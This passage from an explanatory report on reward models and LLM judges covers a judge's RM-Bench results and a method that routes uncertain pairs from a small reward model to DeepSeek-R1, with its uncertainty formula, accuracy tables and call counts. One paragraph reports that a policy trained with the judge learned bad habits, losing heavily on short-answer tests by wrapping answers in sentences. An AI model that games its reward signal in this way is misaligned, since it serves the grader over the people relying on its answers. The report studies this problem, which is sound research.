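The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, and NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3%. An additional reward term encouraged the finished judge to use each ranking about as often as it appeared in the labels. This reduced the mismatch from 0.327 to 0.083 (0 is a perfect match) without lowering accuracy. However, the new preference labels for Indian languages came from Google's Gemini Flash, and the researchers have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

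Despite these improvements, a policy trained with the judge still learned bad habits. It gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short answer copied from a passage, because it had learned to put the answer inside a sentence.

### Asking a stronger judge only about uncertain pairs

A measure of uncertainty can also help a developer decide when to pay for a larger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a small model to compare most pairs and send those it is unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The small model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, outputs one number for the difference between two responses and writes no text.

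Its uncertainty score measures how unlike the training data a pair is. For each pair, the model computes a list of features $\phi$, and the score is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\Sigma$ summarizes the training data and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The score is close to 1 for familiar kinds of pairs and rises for unfamiliar ones. The researchers deliberately chose this measure instead of the closeness of the verdict. If people themselves disagree about a pair, a stronger judge can't settle it, but a stronger judge may well know more about an unfamiliar topic.

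| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of pairs to the stronger judge captured 86% of the possible gain. On RM-Bench, where style can mislead the small model, sending 44% captured only 69%. The method never sends pairs that look familiar, even if the small model gets them wrong. It also reduced time less than it reduced calls. On RewardBench, 43% of the calls took 55% of the time, because DeepSeek-R1 needed longer for the uncertain pairs.

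The gains for a trained policy were modest. A Llama model trained on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses each, scored 28.1% on Arena-Hard when the small model provided all the rewards. Sending 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

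The method takes far fewer calls than voting on every pair. That training run used 21,363 calls to DeepSeek-R1. One call per pair would have taken about 117,000, and eight votes per pair about 934,000, or 44 times as many as the run used. Xu and colleagues did not test voting, so their results don't show how much accuracy the extra calls would add. In *J1*, 32 votes added only 0.8 points for the larger judge. A developer could also combine the methods by voting only on the uncertain pairs. Three votes on each would have taken about 64,000 calls, a little more than half as many as one call per pair.

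The same approach could reduce the number of calls needed for order swapping. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows that a judge's internal activations during a single call contain information about whether its verdict would change if the responses were swapped. A developer who can read those activations could make the second call only when the verdict seems likely to change.
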